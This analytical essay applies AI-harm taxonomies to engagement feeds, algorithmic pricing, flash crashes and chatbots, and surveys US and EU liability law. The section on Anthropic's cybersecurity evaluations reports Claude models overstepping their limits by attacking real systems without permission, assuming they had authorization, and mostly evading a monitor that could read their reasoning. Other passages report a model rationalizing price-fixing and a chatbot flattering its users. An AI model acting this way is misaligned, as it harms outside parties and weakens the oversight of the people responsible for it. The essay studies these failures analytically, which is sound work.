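Most of the systems in these cases did what their owners asked, so they are hard to classify under definitions that depend on someone's intent. Shah and colleagues' four tests give some of the harms two labels and others none.

### Feeds and chatbots

Facebook's feed after 2018 does not count as misuse, which requires a user who wants the harm and a developer who doesn't. Facebook, the developer, chose the weights. The political parties that wrote nastier posts were users, but they wanted votes, and they used the feed as its weights encouraged.

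Misalignment is harder to rule out. An insult could outrank a holiday photo because of the weight on comments. That weight was part of the system, which makes it an intrinsic reason, so the label depends on whether the designers would endorse the resulting ranking. In January 2018 they probably wouldn't have, since Zuckerberg presented the new objective as good for users. But by 2020, according to an internal memo, he would not launch a fix that materially reduced the same objective. If that counts as endorsement, the feed was no longer misaligned, even though it had not improved.

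A company can arguably endorse an objective without endorsing every reason for showing a post. It may want comments, for example, but reject showing people whatever makes them furious. Shah and colleagues' definition refers to the reasons behind harmful outputs, so it could count a feed as misaligned when its designers endorse the objective but not the reason a post was shown. More feeds would be misaligned on this stricter reading. Applying it would require asking the designers, who have a strong incentive to disown a reason once it has caused a scandal.

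Most of the alleged harm builds up over weeks or years of scrolling, so it does not count as a mistake, which requires a short sequence of outputs. The remaining label is structural risk. Facebook could change its ranking weights on its own, and sometimes did, so harm that came only from those weights was not structural under the summary definition. It would be structural if, after such a change, bored users simply moved to a rival feed that still ranked posts the old way. The fuller definition is broader because it includes structural risks that arise from "individual human proclivities", which presumably include a taste for quarrels.

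Shah and colleagues classify sycophancy as misalignment but AI entertainment and companions as structural risk, so their examples don't settle which label applies. In their example of sycophancy, users say whether they like an argument and ask an assistant to comment on it, and the assistant agrees with them 80% of the time. One possible intrinsic reason is that raters rewarded answers that matched their own views. Another is that part of the model infers how the user feels, and this affects the assistant's verdict.

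One product can show both misalignment and structural harm. A companion app that learns from users' approval may flatter someone every day and, after a year, replace their friends. The flattery would be misalignment and the lost friendships would be structural harm, although the same reward signal produced both. A tester can catch the app changing its verdict to suit the user, but may find nothing wrong with any single pleasant conversation that contributes to the lost friendships. Separating the two harms is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it is less helpful for deciding who caused them, because the developer chose the reward in both cases.

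Critch and Russell discuss the two problems together under Type 3. A system that learns from user feedback may succeed partly by deceiving users about how helpful it is. One that learns from engagement may succeed by "racketeering", which means creating new problems that make users rely on it more. In both cases, a single system can fail a single user, however long the harm takes.

### Whether one seller could have prevented high prices

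Pricing software for petrol stations fails the first three tests. The station owners wanted higher margins, and a supplier of pricing software would presumably endorse that, so neither misuse nor misalignment applies. The high prices lasted too long to be a mistake. The remaining test is whether changing one seller's program would have prevented them.

In German markets with two or three stations, any one owner could have kept margins down by not adopting the software. The harm there was therefore not structural under the summary definition, though it might be in a larger market. This is odd because the harm seems to have come from how the programs responded to one another. The definition also excludes the small markets where the evidence of harm is clearest.

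Shah and colleagues probably didn't intend this. In a footnote, they say that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", where many people rely on many AI systems, would be primarily structural.

Another problem is that the definition doesn't specify how much prevention is enough. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments with language models, making one of two patient sellers impatient prevented only about half of the overcharge.

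The label can also depend on who built the model. In a September 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 rationalized taking part in price-fixing during a business evaluation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Anthropic counts this as misalignment. If a specialist supplier's program, built to raise margins, did the same thing, the supplier might well endorse the behaviour, in which case the program would not be misaligned, even though customers could pay the same price.

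### A crash that lasted minutes

Waddell & Reed's selling program comes closest to a mistake. It did not measure how many buyers remained, so the harm depended on a fact outside the system. Nobody wanted the crash, and prices fell within minutes. Someone who blames the use of trading volume as a proxy could call it misalignment instead, since that flaw was in the program's instructions.

The structural label fits poorly if the cause was the sale itself, because Shah and colleagues' fuller definition requires time to counteract the cause. Nobody could have agreed on a new market rule between 2:32 and 2:45. But regulators had much longer to notice that market makers had no duty to keep buying E-minis, or that a program could treat rapid trading as a sign of many buyers.

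To label a case, it is more useful to ask what danger would remain after the obvious repair than to trace the cause further back, because most accidents have a long history. Knight Capital had left its unused code in place for years before it ran again in 2012, but the obvious repair would have removed almost all the danger. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a slower sale would have left the market just as fragile.

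The crash was mainly a mistake that one seller could probably have prevented. The continuing risk of crashes deserves a different label because it was structural, and no single trader could have removed it. Much of the disagreement about flash crashes may come from some people classifying the crash and others the risk.

### The labels side by side

The table applies three other taxonomies to the same cases. In the column for Bengio and colleagues, every entry except the chatbot's is an analogy, because the other systems are not general-purpose AI.

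| Case | Shah and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed after 2018 | Misalignment if the designers reject the reason for the ranking; otherwise perhaps no label | Type 3, then Type 4 once the company expects harm | Human or AI; unintentional, then intentional; after deployment | Systemic |
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Misalignment | Type 3 | AI; unintentional; after deployment | Malfunction |
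| Petrol prices | No clear label in small markets; structural in larger ones | Type 1 if many firms wrote the software; probably Type 2 if one did | Other; intent unclear; after deployment | Systemic |
| Crash of 6 May 2010 | Mistake for the sale; structural for the fragile market | Type 1 | Other; unintentional; after deployment | Systemic |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Mistake | Type 2 | Human; unintentional; after deployment | Malfunction |

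The taxonomies are easiest to apply to the chatbot update and Knight Capital, where the owner rejected what the system did. They are harder to apply to the feed and the petrol prices because the owners got something they wanted.

Some labels depend on further choices. Critch and Russell's label for petrol prices depends on whether one firm supplied the software, which the researchers who studied the German market could not tell. A small supplier probably wouldn't have expected a major impact on society, which would make the case Type 2. Slattery and colleagues give coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, but Knight's error did its damage only once the system was live.

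A feed whose owner expects harm can be labeled "human", "intentional" and "after deployment", the same combination that covers criminals who misuse a finished system. It is the most common combination in the earlier version of the repository, at 18% of all risks.

Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by subject, and they cite Critch and Russell's description of willful indifference under "competitive dynamics". Critch and Russell were criticizing creators who knowingly let a product cause harms such as mental illness, but the heading makes this sound more like a criticism of the market.

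A taxonomy can have overlaps and gaps without being wrong. Shah and colleagues recommend that developers respond to a mixed harm with safeguards from each relevant area, so an overlap may only add some work. Critch and Russell avoid gaps partly by treating Type 1 as a hedge in case the other types miss something, which makes Type 1 broad, but it can still be useful.

Labels cause problems when a decision depends on choosing just one. A court that awards damages has to name who pays them, and a company may assign each category to a different team. A label can also place a harm outside someone's responsibilities. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their safety plan, so a developer who followed only that plan would work on flattery but might ignore how AI companions affect friendship. The risk of abuse is greatest when the company that caused a harm chooses the label for it.

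### Changing one fact at a time

Changing a single fact shows which details a taxonomy responds to.

| Changed fact | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| An internal study shows that a feed causes harm, and the company keeps running it | Shah and colleagues: misalignment may become no label. Critch and Russell: Type 3 becomes Type 4. Slattery and colleagues: unintentional becomes intentional. | Bengio and colleagues: systemic |
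| A seller's prompt rewards high prices for their own sake | Shah and colleagues: misuse, if the model's developer opposes it. Slattery and colleagues: human and intentional. Bengio and colleagues: malicious use, if overcharging counts as the intended harm. | Critch and Russell: the creators' type, unless the seller counts as a creator |
| A spoofer is active during a crash | The spoofing gets its own label, such as malicious use. | The crash keeps its labels if it would have happened anyway |

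The internal study makes the company more responsible, but it unfortunately also makes the system harder to call misaligned under Shah and colleagues' labels. Critch and Russell's tree avoids this problem. If the company instead changed the feed as soon as it saw the study, it would have a good argument that the case still belongs in Type 3.

The prompts in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues asked for long-run profit, an ordinary business goal. A prompt that rewarded a high price even when a lower one would earn more would show a clearer wish to overcharge. If a shopkeeper gave that prompt to a general-purpose model whose developer forbids collusion, Shah and colleagues could call the result misuse. If a software supplier built the same prompt into its own product, the misuse label would no longer apply, because the developer would also want the outcome.

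Navinder Sarao was spoofing on 6 May 2010, so the question is whether the market would have crashed without him. If Aldrich and colleagues are right, it would have, and his guilt does little to explain the crash. If his orders had instead driven away the buyers, stopping him alone would have prevented that day's crash, and malicious use would be a fair label for it.

### When the operator and the model both go wrong

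Anthropic's security tests are a useful check on this method because the company changed its own label. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the three incidents known at the time. The company considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks despite the possible harm.

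Shah and colleagues' distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reasons explains the change. According to the July account, the models lacked a crucial fact, so the attacks looked like mistakes. The September investigation tested whether they could have worked that fact out. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The information was available to it, so the reason for the harm was at least partly intrinsic.

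Stronger evidence that the internet connection was real did not reliably stop the model, either. When Anthropic replayed one decision with such evidence, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route every time.

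Claude Opus 4.7 is a more mixed case. It recognized that its target was real but assumed it had permission. In replays, it engaged with the target about 69% of the time. A notice on the target's system denying access reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The original prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, so the operator shares more of the blame here. But the model also failed to check whether it had permission, and when the researchers asked who had authorized the attack, it always conceded it had overstepped.

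Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation would not have removed the models' tendency to overreach, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

The outcome also depends on the model. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the models that did harm correctly believed they were in a simulation.

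Both explanations are therefore correct. The operator's error exposed real systems to the models, and the models' reasoning led them to attack. Bengio and colleagues' label "malfunction" could cover both failures, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Slattery and colleagues would probably classify the incidents as pre-deployment, even though the victims were outside the laboratory, because they define deployment as use by end users.

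The July label also relied heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs, which Anthropic later regretted. One of Anthropic's automated monitors had the same weakness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had the model's reasoning, and about half when it didn't. A company's statements about what it intended for its feed deserve similar caution.

### Who each label makes answerable

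Labeling a case misuse usually places the blame on the user, who could be a member of the public or a shopkeeper who prompts a system to collude. The developer is then responsible mainly for making misuse difficult.

Calling a case "misalignment" directs attention to the developer, because the label places the source of the harm in the system or its training. It can also lead people to blame the operator too little. Anthropic trained the models and shared responsibility for the tests, so it did not shift the blame to another company when it changed the label. If a customer had misconfigured the network, the choice between "operational failure" and "misalignment" could have decided which company had to pay.

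Classifying a harm as a mistake tends to make the operator answerable for it. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect and introducing it in stages. The developer can help with all three, but the operator often makes the final decision, as Knight did when it deployed its new code.

Calling a harm structural suggests that responsibility lies with a regulator or with nobody in particular. Shah and colleagues' overview describes structural harms as ones where "no single agent is at fault", so the label by definition rules out blaming any one agent. For Type 1 harms, Critch and Russell want institutions that can observe how the systems of many companies interact, since the danger may not be visible to any single company. The label "systemic" similarly suggests a problem for governments.

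Under Type 4, the creators are responsible for harm they expected and allowed. This label best fits a company that keeps running a harmful feed after its own research showed the damage. Calling that feed structural would suggest waiting for a regulator, even if the company could reduce the harm itself by changing a few weights.

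## Who is liable for engagement-driven design

American courts have begun to decide who is liable for harm from engagement-driven design without needing the terms "misuse" or "misalignment". Lawyers for injured users argue that the feed is a dangerous product, and that the company should have designed it differently or warned people, much as they would argue about a car with a badly placed fuel tank.

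### Suing over the product instead of the posts

In the United States, lawsuits against social networks over harmful posts usually fail because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A company that shows a million children a video of a dangerous stunt usually isn't liable for it, though the person who filmed it may be.

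Plaintiffs have therefore started to sue over features that the company designed, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic recommendations. They can make several kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to prove | Whether the company's knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this harmed the plaintiff | Yes, including what it should have known |
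| Strict liability for a design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and harmed the plaintiff | Usually not |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger, and this harmed the plaintiff | Yes, including what it should have known |
| Consumer deception | The company misled the public about something that mattered to them | It depends on the state |

A *design defect* is a danger in a product's plan, so every copy has it. In California, a plaintiff can prove one by showing that the product is less safe than ordinary users expect, or that the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. But strict liability applies to products, and software companies argue that an app is a service. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge who oversees California's state cases, rejected the strict liability claims in 2023 and let the negligence claims continue.

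Every plaintiff who claims an injury also has to prove causation. In California, it is enough that the company's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, even if family troubles or bullying also contributed. Jurors decide causation for each plaintiff individually, which suits a harm that may fall heavily on a few teenagers and barely affect the average one, but they have no control group for judging an app's effect on one person.

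### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively from a young age. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, for her depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

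In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors found that YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that YouTube knew, or should reasonably have known, that its design or operation was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way. The legal news service MLex reports that jurors reached the same conclusions about Meta, and found that both companies had failed to warn adequately of the danger and had acted with malice.

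The form combines "knew" with "should have known", so a yes to that question doesn't show which of the two the jurors believed. The finding of malice is more informative. California's Civil Code defines malice to include despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, and requires clear and convincing evidence of it before a jury can award punitive damages. Conscious disregard is close to recklessness, so the jurors could find malice without believing that anyone at either company wanted to hurt a child.

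The jury split 10 to 2, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil case. Half of the award was compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. The other half was punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*.

These sums are trivial for companies of this size, but K.G.M.'s case was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that thousands of other lawsuits make similar accusations. A thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion. However, the verdict doesn't bind other juries, and two of the twelve jurors sided with the companies on negligence.

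On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta and Google appealed in July. Meta's spokesperson had already called the plaintiff's theory an attempt to "improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment", in a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

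The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The state's attorney general had sued over online safety as well as addictive design, and had accused Meta of enabling child exploitation. The award was much larger than the Los Angeles award, but because it also covered these other claims, it doesn't measure how much harm a ranking system does.

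### What Meta knew

Nearly every claim against Meta depends on what the company knew and when. A company that could not have foreseen a harm has a good defence to negligence, but if its own researchers described the harm and it carried on, jurors may well conclude that it consciously accepted the risk.

The attorneys general who began investigating Instagram in 2021 concluded that Meta had deliberately made the app addictive to children, documented the harm to their mental health internally and not told parents, according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They sued Meta in October 2023. At the trial in August 2026, the court heard that Meta's internal studies had found young users were exposed to harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company admitted publicly (Michigan Public, 2026).

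The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly although very few teenagers used it. This is useful evidence of fault because a company that advertises a safety feature can hardly say it was unaware of the problem, and its usage figures show whether it had reason to think the feature was helping.

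None of this proves that the ranking system caused the harm. Young users can have bad experiences through private messages or in posts from classmates, and a survey that counts those experiences doesn't show how many of them a different design would have prevented. Meta disputed the claims and said it had always acted reasonably and lawfully. But the states needed to settle the scientific dispute less than K.G.M. did, because part of their case was about deception, and there they could compare what Meta told the public with what it had found.

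A company that studies its users creates documents that can later be used against it, which gives companies that do no such research a legal advantage. The "should have known" standard partly removes this advantage, since a company can be negligent without having done any research. Even so, an executive who reads about these trials might reasonably decide to commission fewer studies or have lawyers supervise them.

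In June 2026, the federal judge in the states' case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to rule for Meta before trial. She found genuine disputes of fact over deception, harmful design and whether Meta knew that children under 13 were using its platforms, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The trial began on 18 August and lasted about a week.

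### Meta's settlement with the states

On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It admitted no wrongdoing. For users aged 13 to 17, Meta agreed to the following terms, which PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes in detail:

- *Time limits.* Teenagers get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Messaging remains available, and neither messages nor videos of at least 22 minutes count towards the two hours. Only a parent can loosen the limits.
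- *Interruptions.* Meta must show a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and impose pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.
- *Ranking.* Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Meta must remind them of the option every 90 days, unless they turn the reminders off, and may not steer their choice.
- *Comparison.* Meta must hide the number of likes by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
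- *Age checks.* Within a year, Meta must apply a method of checking age to every user covered by the settlement. If it uses a commercial method, at most 3% of users aged 13 to 15 may be wrongly classed as adults.

An independent auditor will report on whether Meta complies. An injunction also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

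The settlement mostly limits how long each child is exposed to Meta's optimizer and leaves its objective unchanged. Meta can still rank posts by engagement, and a teenager who ignores the reminders will keep the personalized feed.

The headline figure of $17 billion is a maximum. PPC Land calculates that Meta must pay at least $12.19 billion over ten years, and at most $17.21 billion. About $459 million of this resolves older complaints, unrelated to engagement, about sharing Facebook users' data. The main guaranteed payment is $1.17 billion a year, less than two days of advertising revenue at the rate Meta reported for the second quarter of 2026. Meta put the total at about $18 billion, probably because it included Texas, which is not among the 47 states but will receive more than $1 billion, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion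 to Texas*.

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent time limits, through a settlement, a law or their own choice, and any of them with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the states comparable sums. If all three adopt the time limits, Meta's own limits tighten to one hour per app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The negotiators evidently thought that one company could reasonably adopt some limits alone, but that stricter ones might just send teenagers to another app. They treated the harm as partly structural, in the taxonomies' sense, but still made Meta pay.

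Gonzalez Rogers entered the federal judgment the same day. The Daily Journal reported that she doubted the conditions for the extra money would ever be met but did not want to prolong a very complicated case "for a tweak". The federal case covered 29 states. Other states had sued in their own courts, and Meta doesn't have to start paying any state until a court has entered that state's judgment. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option.

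Private individuals and school districts can still sue, because the settlement releases only the states' claims. But they generally can't use the agreement as evidence against Meta, so they will have to prove their cases without it.

### Whether ranking is an editorial choice

Many people who dislike Meta still think the design theory is a mistake. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, on which every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted, so he concludes that the features do nothing without the users' content. He also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, who argues that a social network's decisions about how to present posts are a publisher's editorial decisions, and who calls the line between design and publication "illusory".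 Every search engine, spam filter and forum sorts what other people wrote. If a plaintiff can call that a design choice, Section 230 protects very little, and a small forum, unlike Meta, can't afford to defend itself in court.

The paint-drying example proves less than Masnick suggests. It shows that content is necessary for the harm, but the design can be necessary too. A badly designed fuel tank is also harmless until somebody fills it, yet its design can still be a cause of the harm that follows.

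The objection is stronger against some features than others. A block on use after midnight works the same way whatever the videos show, and Meta makes its own cosmetic filters. Ranking is harder to separate from content, because its purpose is to select content. Piccardi and colleagues re-sorted people's feeds on X without changing the pool of available posts, and showed that ranking has an effect of its own. But it had that effect by changing which posts people saw, which is what Goldman means by an editorial decision.

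American courts have given different answers:

- *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Two boys died with a friend in a high-speed car crash, after one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the parents sue, because their claim was about a feature Snap had made and didn't depend on anything the boys posted.
- *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023). Gonzalez Rogers went through the alleged defects one at a time. She let claims about weak parental controls and age checks proceed, but held that Section 230 blocked product claims about the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement.
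- *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". A different appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them.
- *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalize the killer. A third appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim, because arranging and sorting posts is part of publishing them.

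Kuhl's June ruling is one of the decisions that favour plaintiffs. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that she held that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She answers the legal objection more convincingly than the practical one, because it is hard to imagine how a juror could judge an algorithm that recommends videos without thinking about the videos themselves.

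The companies also rely on the First Amendment, which protects editorial judgement as a form of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that compiling a feed according to a platform's own standards is expressive, but it declined to decide about feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A company that ranks by engagement therefore can't easily defend its ranking as its own judgement and also blame users for what they clicked on, because saying that the algorithm merely follows clicks weakens its claim to be an editor.

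The appeal from Los Angeles could resolve some of this for California. Until then, the verdict doesn't establish a general rule that engagement ranking is negligent, because jurors considered each platform's design as a whole. They didn't have to separate the harm caused by ranking from the harm caused by notifications or autoplay.

### Chatbots that write the harmful words

A chatbot company has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity because its own model writes the answers. The dispute is instead about whether those answers are a product, protected speech or both.

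In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas it expressed, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

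*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, concerns a 16-year-old who discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before his death that April. His parents are suing OpenAI for negligence, failure to warn and strict liability for a design defect. They claim that the company designed GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence and rushed the model's safety testing. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions.

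OpenAI denied responsibility for the boy's death, arguing in part that he had misused ChatGPT. Its terms forbade him to use the service without a parent's permission or to seek help with self-harm. Misuse in Shah and colleagues' taxonomy requires a user who wants the harm, but in product liability law it can simply mean that the injured person used a product in the wrong way. That usually protects the manufacturer only if nobody could have foreseen the use, and some unhappy teenagers can be expected to confide in a chatbot.

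The boy died before OpenAI released the update that it later publicly admitted had made GPT-4o too flattering. The admission therefore can't by itself show what the company knew while he was using an earlier version. To show that, his parents would need internal records from before his death.

### The European approach

The European Union regulates the design of large platforms directly, without waiting for an injured person to sue. Under Article 34 of its Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks that come from their design, including their recommender systems. They must do this at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and negative effects on minors, elections and public debate. Article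 35 requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find.

The Digital Services Act uses "systemic" in a more demanding sense than Bengio and colleagues do, since their label can suggest that nobody is at fault. Under the Act, one company's recommender can create a systemic risk, and that company has to reduce it. The required assessments also make it much harder for a platform to claim it didn't know about a harm, because it must look for the harm and record what it finds.

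The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, has opened several cases about addictive design. One ended in August 2024, when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a programme that gave people in Europe points for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that the design of TikTok's main app broke the Act. According to PPC Land, the Commission issued preliminary findings on 29 April that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13, and further preliminary findings on 10 July about addictive design, naming infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can still answer. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

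Fines don't compensate users, but Article 54 lets them seek compensation for losses that a platform causes by breaking the Act. They must claim under national law and show that the breach caused their loss.

Some injured users may do better under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's own servers, so Europeans can avoid much of the argument over whether an app is a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company knew of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

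The directive has limits that matter for feeds:

- It covers medically recognized damage to psychological health, but not wasted time, worse relationships or a more hostile political climate.
- Its preamble says that information is not a product, so European courts may face their own version of the dispute over design and content.
- A company can generally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Given the disagreement among researchers about teenagers and social media, platforms will probably try this defence.
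- It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An app that people already use would probably come under the new rules only once the company had substantially changed it.

People whose losses fall outside the directive have to prove fault under national law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make that easier. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who wants to prove what a company knew about its recommender will depend on the disclosure rules of the country where they sue, which are often much narrower than the American rules that brought Meta's internal studies into court.

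## Who is liable for algorithmic prices and market crashes

In the United States, two petrol-station managers who agree on a price commit a crime. If their software sets the same price without any agreement, they have usually broken no law, although drivers pay just as much. Trading firms face stricter rules, and regulators can penalize some of them for a faulty program even if nobody meant harm.

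### Why antitrust law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices in Atlantic City, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described such an agreement as a "unity of purpose" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Prosecutors who prove that competitors agreed on prices don't have to show that anyone paid more, and a convicted manager can go to prison for up to ten years.

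Conspirators rarely leave a written agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Plaintiffs must show more than that competitors' prices moved together, since each firm may have reacted to the same market. The additional evidence they need is called *plus factors*, such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, the first two prove little, because each seller can see that a price cut would start a price war.

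The law professor Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. In the earlier example of two sellers, the competitive price was 4 and the joint-monopoly price 5.50. A seller who stays at 5.50 because the other would match any cut is independently making a sensible decision. To forbid this, a court would have to order the seller to ignore its rival's likely reaction, or set the correct price itself. Turner thought courts were badly suited to either task.

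The Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But when it challenged makers of petrol additives for practices that helped them match prices, a federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that it also had to show something further, such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. The lack of a business reason would be hard to show against a shop that buys pricing software, because the shop has an obvious one.

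### A cartel that wrote code

Liability is easiest to assign when sellers agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins and other poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace did this in 2013 and 2014. Topkins wrote code to implement the agreement, and in 2015 he agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. In 2016, the British competition authority fined the poster seller Trod £163,371 for a similar arrangement with a competitor. The competitor was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

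The pricing software helped the sellers keep their agreements, but they had already broken the law by agreeing. Blaming the algorithm would be a weak defense, because it did what the sellers had agreed to make it do.

### RealPage and the shared adviser

RealPage, the rent-setting company, relied less on direct contact between competitors, because landlords could follow its software's recommendations without speaking to each other. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential lease data, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords.

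The two sides settled in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains these main terms:

- *Live recommendations.* RealPage may not use competing owners' private data when it recommends a rent, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own. Even then, the data must come from another metropolitan area.
- *Training.* It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The models may not identify geographic effects more local than a whole state.
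- *Symmetry.* If the software limits how much a recommended rent can rise in a day, it must apply the same percentage limit to cuts.
- *Overrides.* RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation, or reward its own staff for getting landlords to accept one.
- *Meetings.* It may not host discussions among its customers about pricing strategies or about market trends based on private data.
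- *Supervision.* A monitor whom the government selects and the court appoints will check whether RealPage complies.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. A pro-enforcement group criticized the deal (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*), but the judge approved it in 2026. WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, reports that North Carolina's own case continues. The state claims that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham metropolitan areas.

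The settlement still lets RealPage use public information, including advertised rents, discounts and vacancies, which is much of what a program needs to detect that a competitor has undercut it. Keppo and colleagues regard their pricing experiments as support for the theory behind the government's case, because prices fell when one seller could no longer see the other's past prices. The comparison is loose, since advertised rents remain visible under the settlement. The ban on private data will probably help most where the rents tenants pay are quite different from those advertised.

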